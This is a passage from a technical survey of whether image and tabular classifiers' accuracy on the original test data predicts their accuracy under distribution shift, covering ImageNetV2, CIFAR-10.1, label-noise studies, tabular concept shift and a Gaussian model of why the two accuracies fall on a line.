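| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
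| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

The ranking hardly changed. PNASNet slipped from first place to third among more than 60 ImageNet models, while AlexNet stayed in 64th place. The old scores also predicted the new ones well. In percentages, the fitted lines are

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

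For an ImageNet model with 80% accuracy on the original test set, the second line gives 88.8 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one. The line is less reliable for weak models such as the Fisher vectors, where it gives 18.8%, more than five points too low. Recht and colleagues got better fits on the probit scale.

### Is overfitting to blame?

The fitted slopes are above 1. On ImageNet, ten extra points on the original test go with about 11 extra points on the new one, and the later models lose the fewest points, even though they have the most tuning behind them. If later models owed more and more of their gains to tuning to the original test images, the slope would fall below 1. For example, a model that rose from 70% to 80% on the original test, with half of the gain coming from tuning, would gain only about five points on fresh images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the distribution gap causes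 most of the drop.

The slopes in percentages make this argument look a little stronger than it is, because the same loss on the probit scale amounts to fewer percentage points for highly accurate models. In the table, the loss in probits is almost identical for the three CIFAR-10 models and rises slightly with accuracy on ImageNet. Severe overfitting should make the loss rise much more with accuracy. But the figures don't show that more accurate models handle the new images better, and mild overfitting could go unnoticed.

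Recht and colleagues point out that tuning could instead inflate every model's score by about the same amount. The points would then still form a steep line, but a lower one. Ruling this out requires fresh data from exactly the original distribution, which neither CIFAR-10.1 nor ImageNetV2 provides.

### The lost MNIST digits

The closest thing to such data comes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the early 1990s. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, worked out how the makers had processed the original scans and recreated the whole test set. As a check, they tested LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on both versions of the 10,000 released digits. Its error was 0.82% on the official images and 0.81% on the recreated ones. On the 50,000 lost digits, it was 1.08%.

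All ten classifiers in the paper's tables did worse on the lost digits, by between 0.08 and 0.41 percentage points. The loss in accuracy is small, but for some of the best networks it means over a third more errors. Overfitting may not explain all of it. Only 48 people wrote half of the released test digits, so the handwriting may differ somewhat between the two sets.

The ranking was again almost perfectly preserved, and the best model on the released digits was also the best on the lost ones. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to pairing, the advantage of comparing classifiers on the same images. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. Their error rates, 2.0% and 1.7%, are each uncertain by about 0.3 points, which is as large as the gap between them. Pairing helps because most of the errors are shared. If 40 digits are misread only by the first classifier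 and 10 only by the second, chance is unlikely to explain the imbalance. The second classifier would still count as better, with 95% confidence, even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. Repeated use of a test set can therefore make the absolute scores unreliable long before it changes the ranking.

Similarity between models also reduces the risk of overfitting. Miller (2022) proved this in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* and found that many image classifiers make very similar predictions. Miller also found no sign of adaptive overfitting on a rebuilt question-answering test.

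### Why were the new ImageNet pictures harder?

If overfitting explains little of the drop, the new images must differ from the old ones. The difference was hard to find at first. In an earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), the same team added half of the new images to the training set and tested a network on the other half. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and to 85.4% in another. The team took this small gain as evidence against a large shift, but the test was weak because it added only about 1,000 images to the 50,000 already in the training set.

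Selection frequency mattered a great deal. Recht and colleagues made two more versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool of Flickr pictures, using only pictures that a larger share of the workers had selected.

| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original (the standard version) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
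| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three test sets contain correctly labelled pictures from one source, and the models' accuracies fall close to a line on each. But average accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest set and the hardest. The size of the drop therefore depends on how closely the selection frequencies match those of the original test set.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching went wrong because each selection frequency was a noisy estimate from about ten workers. They compare it to flipping every coin ten times in a pile of fair coins and a pile of trick coins that always land heads. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times and seem to match the trick coins. On the next ten flips, those fair coins will land heads about half the time.

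The original ImageNet pictures had already been filtered for high selection frequency, while most Flickr candidates had not. A candidate that scored 0.75 was therefore more likely than an original picture with the same score to be a worse picture whose score was too high by chance. Matching the scores let in too many of these pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model. They assume that true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, and that those of the original images follow a beta distribution with parameters α + 1 and β. With n workers per picture, the matched set behaves like a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the intended distribution and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2 and n is 10, the unfiltered share is 4/14, or 29%. This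 share shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the first measurement it had been slightly higher for the new images. The new workers had passed stricter screening, so the researchers also reanalysed the old data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

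They then estimated how accurate the models would be if the two sets had the same true selection frequencies. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker scores cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those scores are noisy, so some bias remains. A standard correction, which estimates the bias from how the result changes when one worker is left out, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By this estimate, 8.1 of the 11.7 points come from the flawed matching. The other 3.6 could reflect overfitting, further differences between the images, or variation among workers that the statistical model doesn't account for.

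The correction also lowers the slope of the line in their set of models from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. The new scores therefore no longer rise clearly faster than the old ones, which makes slight overfitting harder to rule out. The relationship is still linear, with no sign of the marked flattening that serious overfitting would cause.

### People and labels

If the new pictures are harder, people might also do worse on them. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five of the paper's authors, who first trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each then labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 new pictures, shuffled together. Any correct label counted, because about a fifth of ImageNet pictures have more than one, such as a picture of a desk with a laptop on it.

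| Labeller | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| FixRes, the best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A, the least accurate | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person E, the most accurate on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All five people scored within one point of their original accuracy on the new pictures, while the models lost between 5 and 8 points. Person A did worse than the FixRes model on the old pictures but better on the new ones. A classifier can therefore be about equally accurate on both sets, and the linear trend relating the models' old and new accuracy doesn't apply to every classifier. Three of the five people had seen the test pictures months earlier, when they prepared the labels, but the two who had not did equally well. With 1,000 pictures per set, each score is uncertain by one or two points.

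This can be consistent with the lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues measured, because a picture can be less obvious at a glance and still be identifiable with care. Their workers picked from a grid of 48 pictures, while the five labellers had a written guide, 100 example images per class and as much time as they wanted. The models' loss of 5 to 8 points probably includes some of the effect of the flawed matching, since Shankar and colleagues did not correct for it.

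The loss is still smaller than the 11 to 14 points in the original study, which suggests that the scoring rule matters. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) likewise attributes part of the ImageNetV2 drop to pictures with several valid labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the original ImageNet test images and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, with similar problems in test sets derived from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) screened ImageNetV2 for pictures that models tend to get wrong. A separate group of 36 models averaged 23% accuracy on these pictures but 45% on the ones whose labels passed a check, so some of the apparent difficulty came from the labels.

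Label errors can also hide overfitting that a faithful rebuild would miss, because models may learn the quirks of the original labelling process. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models on the original pictures with improved labels. For the less accurate half of the models, old and new scores followed a line with a slope of 0.86, but the relationship weakened for the more accurate models. Shankar and colleagues, by contrast, found an almost perfectly linear relationship between ordinary and multi-label accuracy across 72 models.

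### A deliberately different dataset

Since ImageNetV2 copies ImageNet's classes, source and labelling method, the stable ranking might depend on those similarities. Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, changed the source and method by rebuilding ImageNet from LAION's web images, which they chose by caption alone. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on this version. Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that people who choose by looking at the images favour typical examples of a class, while choosing by caption lets in more variety. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), in a review of such datasets, notes that the ranking of models was still stable.

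Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, changed the classes as well and retrained the models from scratch. Their dataset has 1,000 classes that are not in ImageNet, such as "cleats", with 1,000 web images each. They labeled the images by automatically matching captions to dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. The two datasets look so different that a network can classify pictures by dataset with 97% accuracy.

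Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures on ImageNot from scratch, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). Since they knew which order to expect, they fixed an equal tuning budget for every architecture in advance, so that they could not keep adjusting a model until it reached its expected rank. The nine architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower, at about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for the best model, against 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. When they divided every score by AlexNet's, the two sets of ratios had a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01.

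The exact match in order is partly luck, because a few of the architectures are nearly tied. The experiment also measures something different from the ImageNetV2 study. Each network was tested on the kind of data it had trained on, so both scores are ID accuracies. The agreement is good evidence that a better architecture for ImageNet is also better for other large image datasets, but it doesn't show how well a network already trained on ImageNet will do on unfamiliar pictures.

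## On which shifts do the two accuracies fall on a line?

CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 closely copy the original test sets, so the lines found on them might not extend to larger changes in the data. To look for the limits of this pattern, Miller and colleagues trained 1,895 models on CIFAR-10, 592 on satellite images, 461 on tissue slides and 197 on camera-trap photographs. They also tested existing ImageNet classifiers and a set of networks for a robotics task. They ran about 100,000 evaluations in total, including those of checkpoints saved during training.

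Earlier studies had mostly compared convolutional networks, which might share weaknesses. Miller and colleagues therefore also tested much older methods, such as nearest neighbours (which gives an image the label of the most similar training images) and logistic regression on raw pixels.

They also chose a wider range of shifts. CINIC-10 and STL-10 have almost the same classes as CIFAR-10, but their pictures come from ImageNet instead of Tiny Images. STL-10 has monkeys instead of frogs, so the comparison uses the nine shared classes. In the robotics task, a network estimates the position and orientation of a household object in a computer-generated image. An estimate counts as correct if it misplaces the object's points by an average of less than 10% of the object's diameter. The OOD images show the same objects on background textures absent from training.

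| Training data | OOD test data | R-squared (probit scale) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
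| Rendered objects | New background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On the satellite data, the points lie close to a line even though the horizontal axis shows average accuracy and the vertical axis shows accuracy in the worst of the five world regions.

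The linear fits were weakest on camera-trap photographs, where pretrained models also followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Some of the scatter may be measurement error, because the score, macro F1, averages over species, many of which appear in ten or fewer test photographs. When Miller and colleagues held one training setting fixed, the error bars of all but one model crossed the fitted line. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the true relationship is loose or just hard to measure.

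Synthetic shifts were less consistent. Of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, eight, including fog, snow and frost, gave an R-squared of at least 0.94. Several others, notably Gaussian noise, showed no clear linear trend. The same corruptions produced straighter trends on ImageNet, and Miller and colleagues don't know why.

Weak classical models fell near the lines fitted to ordinary networks' accuracies on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but less so on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Fitting the results on ImageNet-A, whose images were filtered using ResNet-50, requires two line segments that meet around that network's accuracy.

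### What moves a model along the line?

A line fitted to many finished models does not show what happens when a developer changes one of them. To find out, Miller and colleagues took three kinds of CIFAR-10 model (a linear classifier, a random-features model and a ResNet), varied one aspect of training at a time, and compared the results with the line they had already fitted.

- **Hyperparameters.** They varied the linear classifier's penalty on large weights from 10⁻⁶ to 10¹⁰, the number of random features from 1 to 16,384, and the ResNet's depth from 18 to 101 layers, among other settings.
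- **Training time.** They tested each ResNet after every one of its 350 passes through the training data.
- **Amount of data.** They trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images.

Each change moved models along the line without shifting the line itself, and R-squared was 0.99 in all three experiments. A strong network whose training is stopped early has about the same OOD accuracy as a weaker, fully trained network with the same ID accuracy. Adding more training images of the same kind raises OOD accuracy only as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicts.

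The many points from training are weaker evidence than they appear, because successive checkpoints of one network make similar predictions. Finding a linear classifier and a deep network on the same line is stronger evidence, because they work so differently. The pattern also held for CINIC-10, artificial fog and satellite images, although the satellite fits were looser for worst-region accuracy (R-squared above 0.91) than for average accuracy (above 0.99).

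Miller and colleagues state their conclusion as a conjecture about particular shifts, such as the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1. For every model trained by ERM on the original training data,

OOD accuracy = Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b), to within one percentage point,

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, Φ reverses it, and a and b are the slope and offset of the line. This is stricter than a high R-squared, which allows a few models to lie far from the line. It also leaves open which other shifts behave this way.

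### Four patterns in a wider survey

Many public datasets come in several versions with the same labels, so researchers can train on one version and test on another. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) collected 36 such datasets in ten tasks, which gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD data. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, varying the learning rate, training time, augmentation and amount of data. They also compared fine-tuning the whole network with fine-tuning only its last layer.

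The two accuracies had a clear rising relationship on only some of the pairs. Wenzel and colleagues describe four patterns:

- **A rising line.** This appeared for every pair in Office-Home, where a network might train on product photographs and face clip art.
- **A vertical line.** In SVIRO, a set of computer-generated images of the rear seats of ten car models, networks trained on one car were almost perfect on that car but varied widely on another.
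- **A horizontal line near zero.** On some pairs in Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset, every network did very badly at the new location, whatever its ID accuracy.
- **No trend.** On other pairs in Terra Incognita, the points formed a shapeless cloud.

A vertical line is a sign of underspecification, in which models with equal ID accuracy differ in OOD accuracy because the training data do not determine which features to use. Wenzel and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If that were the reason, the same networks should do best on every OOD dataset, but their order looked largely random from one pair of datasets to another.

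Across the SVIRO cars, DeiT, a vision transformer, had a lower average error than DenseNet, a convolutional network, both on the training car (1.4% against 4.7%) and on other cars (21.9% against 27.4%). These averages suggest that the order of the models is not entirely random.

The way researchers choose the ID test set can also make a line vertical. Camera traps take photographs in bursts. The first version of the WILDS camera-trap dataset split these photographs at random between the training and ID test sets, so near-identical pictures of one animal could end up in both. When Miller and colleagues used that version, their fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores but widely different OOD scores. The clearer trend in their main results comes from a later version, which split the photographs by date.

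The two accuracies fall on a line for the camera-trap images in WILDS but not for those in Terra Incognita. The choice of networks probably doesn't explain the difference, because Wenzel and colleagues also found a clear relationship on the WILDS version. A more likely explanation is the variety of the training data. The WILDS networks trained on images from 243 cameras, but each Terra Incognita network trained on a single location, so it couldn't learn which parts of the scene would change elsewhere.

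The survey's networks also varied less in quality than Miller and colleagues' models, because all of them were pretrained on ImageNet. This narrower range alone makes a trend harder to see, so the two studies disagree somewhat less than their conclusions suggest.

### Is it still worth improving ID accuracy?

Wenzel and colleagues advise anyone who wants better OOD accuracy to focus on reducing ID error. OOD accuracy did not tend to fall as ID accuracy rose in any of the 172 pairs, so choosing the network with the best ID accuracy was never systematically harmful. ID error also predicted OOD error better than the other measures that need only one dataset, including confidence calibration and resistance to adversarial attack. Error on artificially corrupted images was nearly as good a predictor by itself, but added almost nothing once ID error was known.

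The prediction is still far from precise. Wenzel and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between ID and OOD error within each pair and found an average of 0.49, weighting tasks equally. Error on other OOD datasets from the same task predicted OOD error better, and they call using it the most reliable way to select a model.

Averaging over tasks makes the relationship look much stronger. The table shows five of the nine architectures.

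| Architecture | Average ID error | Average OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 10.1% | 36.4% |
| Swin | 11.1% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.4% | 40.6% |
| Mixer | 14.2% | 42.5% |
| DenseNet | 14.5% | 44.3% |

The order is the same in both columns, and the other four architectures change it only slightly. ID accuracy is therefore a good guide for choosing an architecture to use on many tasks, but much less dependable for choosing a network for one particular shift.

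### Tabular data

Hospitals, banks and governments keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembles 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from such data and compares 19 methods, including neural networks, algorithms designed for distribution shift, and boosted decision trees, which are still among the best methods for tables.

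The size of the drop varied widely. The best tuned tree model lost 34.5 points of accuracy in predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly, but only 1.3 points in predicting income in a new region.

Gardner and colleagues report a linear trend with a correlation of 0.81 (an R-squared of about 0.66), but they calculated it from all tasks and methods together. Wenzel and colleagues warn against such pooling because some tasks are easier than others on both distributions. The pooled points can then show a rising trend even if, within each task, models with higher ID accuracy do no better on the new data. The correlation is therefore of little use for choosing a model for a given task.

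The four tasks furthest from the trend were those in which the share of positive labels changed most. ID accuracy and the change in label frequencies together accounted for about 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. This figure has the same weakness, because the change in label frequencies has one value per task and so can't explain why one model does better than another on the same task.

No method consistently beat the boosted trees. The algorithms designed for distribution shift tended to have smaller gaps between ID and OOD accuracy, but only because their ID accuracy was lower. A model with lower ID accuracy can lie above the line without being more accurate on the OOD data.

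### When the same row needs a different answer

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fitted a separate line to each shift and found much weaker relationships between the two accuracies. Its testbed, WhyShift, compares 22 methods, each with 200 hyperparameter settings, on census and traffic data. Most of the shifts are between places, such as from California to Puerto Rico.

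They argue that tables are especially prone to concept shift, a change in p(y|x), because tables leave out much of what determines the label. A photograph of a dog usually contains everything a person needs to label it. A census row gives a person's age, education and occupation, but not the state of the local economy. If u stands for the missing facts, then

p(y|x) = Σ p(u|x) p(y|x, u),

where the sum runs over the possible values of u. Even if the full relationship p(y|x, u) is the same everywhere, p(y|x) changes when the missing facts differ between places.

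The line can break when the relationship between features and labels changes. Suppose that 70% of managers with degrees earn more than $50,000 in California, but only 40% do in Puerto Rico. A model that predicts a high income for all of them is right 70% of the time in California and 40% in Puerto Rico. One that predicts a low income is right 30% and 60% of the time. Learning the Californian pattern for this group raises accuracy in California (ID) and lowers it in Puerto Rico (OOD), while improvements on groups whose incomes follow the same pattern in both places raise both accuracies. Two models with equal ID accuracy can then have quite different OOD accuracies.

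Under pure covariate shift, the best answer for each input stays the same. A model that learns this answer for some inputs gains accuracy on both distributions, although it may gain more on the one where those inputs are more common. This favours the two accuracies rising together but does not guarantee that they fall on a straight line.

Liu and colleagues measured how much each kind of shift contributed by comparing the two places on the kinds of row that are common in both. They weighted each row x in proportion to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are its frequencies in the two places. Any difference in accuracy that remains after this weighting comes from the labels. They calculated the drops in the table for a tuned boosted-tree model, and R-squared for all the methods and settings.

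| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to concept shift | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.841 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.749 |
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.379 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.371 |
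| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.191 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.038 |

The two shifts with little concept shift have the tightest lines. This fits the explanation, but there are only two of them, and Liu and colleagues created one by changing the mix of ages within California. Among the other five shifts, the share due to concept shift does not predict how loose the line is. The taxi data have the largest share but also the tightest line.

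Concept shift seems to be common in tabular data. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of source and target data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of the pairs, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 80%. The popular benchmarks that compare demographic groups had not revealed this, because on them a model trained on the largest group was nearly as accurate on the smallest group as the best model for that group.

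Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between concept shift and the loss of accuracy, but a strong link between that loss and changes in label frequencies. The two results may be compatible, because the overall frequency of a label is the average of p(y|x) over all the rows. It can change because the rows change, because p(y|x) changes, or both, so the link with label frequencies doesn't rule out concept shift as the cause.

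### A line made by broken models

One proposed remedy for concept shift in tables is to use what language models have learned from text. A program turns each row into a sentence, a language model converts the sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an ordinary classifier trains on the embeddings. *Data Curation Matters* tested this by predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, using census data from five US states and Puerto Rico. It used embeddings from four language models and 4,615 model configurations.

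Many of the classifiers collapsed, giving the same answer for every person, although classifiers with the same settings had worked on the original table. A collapsed classifier's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is correct. All the classifiers that collapse to the same answer therefore land on a single point in the plot, which can create a line where none existed.

Suppose 50 working models have ID accuracies around 80% and OOD accuracies around 75%, with standard deviations of one and two points. The two accuracies are unrelated among these models. Another 50 models have collapsed and give the same answer for everyone, which is right for 60% of people in the ID data and 65% in the OOD data. The best line through all 100 points has an R-squared of about 0.92, but it doesn't help in choosing among the working models.

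*Data Curation Matters* found that collapse inflated R-squared in this way. Its experiments cover only one prediction task, so they do not show how common the problem is elsewhere. A simple precaution would be to remove every model that gives only one answer before fitting the line.

The table below groups the shifts by how closely the models' two accuracies followed a line. For the Wenzel survey, it describes the pattern in the plots instead of giving an R-squared.

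| Kind of shift | Examples | Relationship between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt test set | CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, ImageNetV2 | Tight line (0.995 to 0.997) |
| Same classes from another image source | CINIC-10, STL-10 | Tight line (0.991 and 0.995) |
| New background textures | Rendered household objects | Tight line (0.975) |
| Later years, worst region | Satellite images | Tight line (0.984) |
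| Artistic style | Office-Home, DomainNet | Clear rising trend |
| Artificial corruption | CIFAR-10-C | Tight for fog and snow, loose or absent for some others |
| New cameras after training on many | WILDS camera traps | Fairly tight if pretrained (0.881), loose if not (0.536) |
| New camera after training on one | Terra Incognita | No line, or uniformly poor OOD accuracy |
| New car interior | SVIRO | Vertical line |
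| New hospital | Camelyon17 | Vertical line or wide scatter |
| Tables, mainly covariate shift | Income by age, insurance over time | Fairly tight (0.841 and 0.749) |
| Tables, mainly concept shift | Income, insurance, taxi and accident data in new places | Loose or absent (0.038 to 0.511) |

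## Why would the two accuracies fall on a line?

If a single number determined a model's accuracy on both distributions, different models' pairs of accuracies would all lie on one curve. Most theories of accuracy on the line rely on such a number. They differ in what the number is and in why a model's other properties hardly matter.

### Easy and hard images

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* contains the simplest explanation, in which a test set is a mixture of easy and hard images. Suppose every model's error rate is twice as high on hard images as on easy ones. If 10% of the original images are hard, a model with an error rate of e on easy images has an overall error rate of 0.9e + 0.1 × 2e = 1.1e. If 30% of the new images are hard, its error rate on them is 1.3e. Every model's new error rate is then about 1.18 times its old one, so plotting the models' new accuracies against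 their old ones gives a straight line.

That line is straight in percentages, while the real trends are straighter on the probit scale. Recht and colleagues later replaced the two groups with a continuous scale of hardness and gave each model a level of skill. Suppose a model with skill s has probability Φ(s − h) of classifying an image of hardness h correctly, and hardness follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation v. The model's accuracy is then

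Φ((s − m) / √(1 + v²)).

On the probit scale, this is linear in s. The same holds for the new images, with their own m and v, so the two probit accuracies are linear in each other. If the new images are harder on average but their difficulty varies just as much, every model's probit accuracy drops by the same amount. This matches CIFAR-10.1, where the three models in the earlier table each dropped by about 0.45 probits.

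Both versions assume most of what they are meant to explain, namely that a single skill level sums up a model and that the same images are hard for all models. Miller and colleagues also point out that nobody knows what hardness corresponds to in the images.

### A Gaussian model of the shift

Miller and colleagues instead assume a specific distribution for the data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, centred on μ when y = +1 and on −μ when y = −1. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and predicts the sign of θ·x, the weighted sum of those numbers.

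The classifier is right whenever y(θ·x) is positive. This quantity follows a bell curve with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Its probability of being positive is therefore

ID accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)).

The probit transform removes Φ and leaves the ratio in brackets, which measures how strongly the classifier picks up the signal relative to the noise.

The shift changes the data in three ways. It multiplies the mean by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and moves the mean a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new mean is μ′ = αμ + βΔ and the new noise is σ′ = γσ. Putting these into the accuracy formula gives

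Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

Without the last term, all classifiers would lie exactly on a line with slope α/γ. The last term depends on the overlap θ·Δ/‖θ‖, the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The squares of the d coordinates of Δ add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√d, and so does a typical overlap with any direction chosen independently of Δ. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line is at most

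(β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy has a probit accuracy of 1.645 on that distribution. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.151, or about 87.5% OOD accuracy. For a classifier with 80% ID accuracy, the probit accuracy falls from 0.842 to 0.589, or about 72.2% OOD accuracy.

Miller and colleagues set d to 100,000, β to 0.5 and σ to about 0.032 in their simulation with these values. The random term then has a standard deviation of 0.05 probits, or about one point of accuracy for the better classifier. If d were only 1,000 and the other values stayed the same, the standard deviation would be 0.5 probits. The better classifier's OOD accuracy would then range from about 74% to 95% within one standard deviation, and no line would be visible.

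The simulated linear classifiers fell close to the predicted line. So did nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), although the theorem doesn't cover them.

The derivation holds for any θ that does not depend on Δ, so it covers every method that uses only the ID training data. More data of the same kind, longer training or a different weight penalty can change θ·μ/(‖θ‖σ), but this only moves the classifier along the line. Miller and colleagues saw the same thing when they varied these settings on CIFAR-10.

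The Gaussian model predicts the line's position less well. It has no constant offset, so a classifier with 50% ID accuracy must have about 50% OOD accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, α/γ would have to be 0.58 to fit the random-features model and 0.79 to fit PyramidNet, so no single value fits both. Some of this mismatch may come from the number of classes, since random guessing is right half the time in the Gaussian model and a tenth of the time on CIFAR-10.

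### What breaks the Gaussian line

The line depends on Δ being independent of the classifier. In one variant of the simulation, Miller and colleagues chose a target classifier and pointed the shift against its weights, with an overlap of −0.03. A random direction would typically have an overlap of about 0.003. By the formula above, this shift lowers the target's accuracy by 0.47 probits more than a typical random one, so a classifier with 95% ID accuracy would score about 75% instead of 87.5%. People exploit the same weakness when they make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a particular model.

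Natural shifts have no such opponent, but they aren't random directions either. For example, a hospital that stains its slides differently changes the colours in a few specific ways. If some models rely on colour and others don't, their overlaps with the shift can be large and vary widely between models.

The independence also fails when the training data contain information about the shift. In another variant, the training set included 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution, whose mean had moved partly in the direction Δ. This raised the classifiers' OOD accuracy and lowered their ID accuracy. For each amount of extra data, the accuracies fell roughly on a separate line, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

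The line can also break under a random shift that the models have learned nothing about, if the shift changes the shape of the noise and not just its scale. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A classifier's probit accuracy is θ·μ/√(θᵀΣθ). If the shift multiplies Σ by a constant, every classifier's probit accuracy shrinks in the same proportion and the points stay on a line. If the shift adds equal noise to every coordinate, the drop in probit accuracy depends on which coordinates the classifier uses.

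Suppose that some coordinates have a noise variance of 0.5 and others 0.005, as in Miller and colleagues' simulation, and that the shift adds 0.125 to each variance. We can then compare two classifiers with 90% ID accuracy.

| Coordinates used | Noise variance before | Noise variance after | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy ones only | 0.5 | 0.625 | 87% |
| Quiet ones only | 0.005 | 0.13 | 60% |

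Training favors the low-noise coordinates because they are reliable, but a little extra noise swamps their signal. In the simulation, the classifiers that did best on the shifted data had a strong ridge penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the training error and so discourages relying heavily on a few coordinates.

### A test on CIFAR-10

This analysis suggested why, in CIFAR-10-C, artificial fog gave a tight line but Gaussian noise did not. The standard noise is isotropic, meaning that it changes each pixel independently and by the same typical amount. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so isotropic noise changes the shape of the images' covariance as well as its scale.

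Miller and colleagues made a second noisy version of the CIFAR-10 test set, using noise with the same covariance as the images and a similar overall strength. They tested the same models on both versions. R-squared was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with the matched noise.

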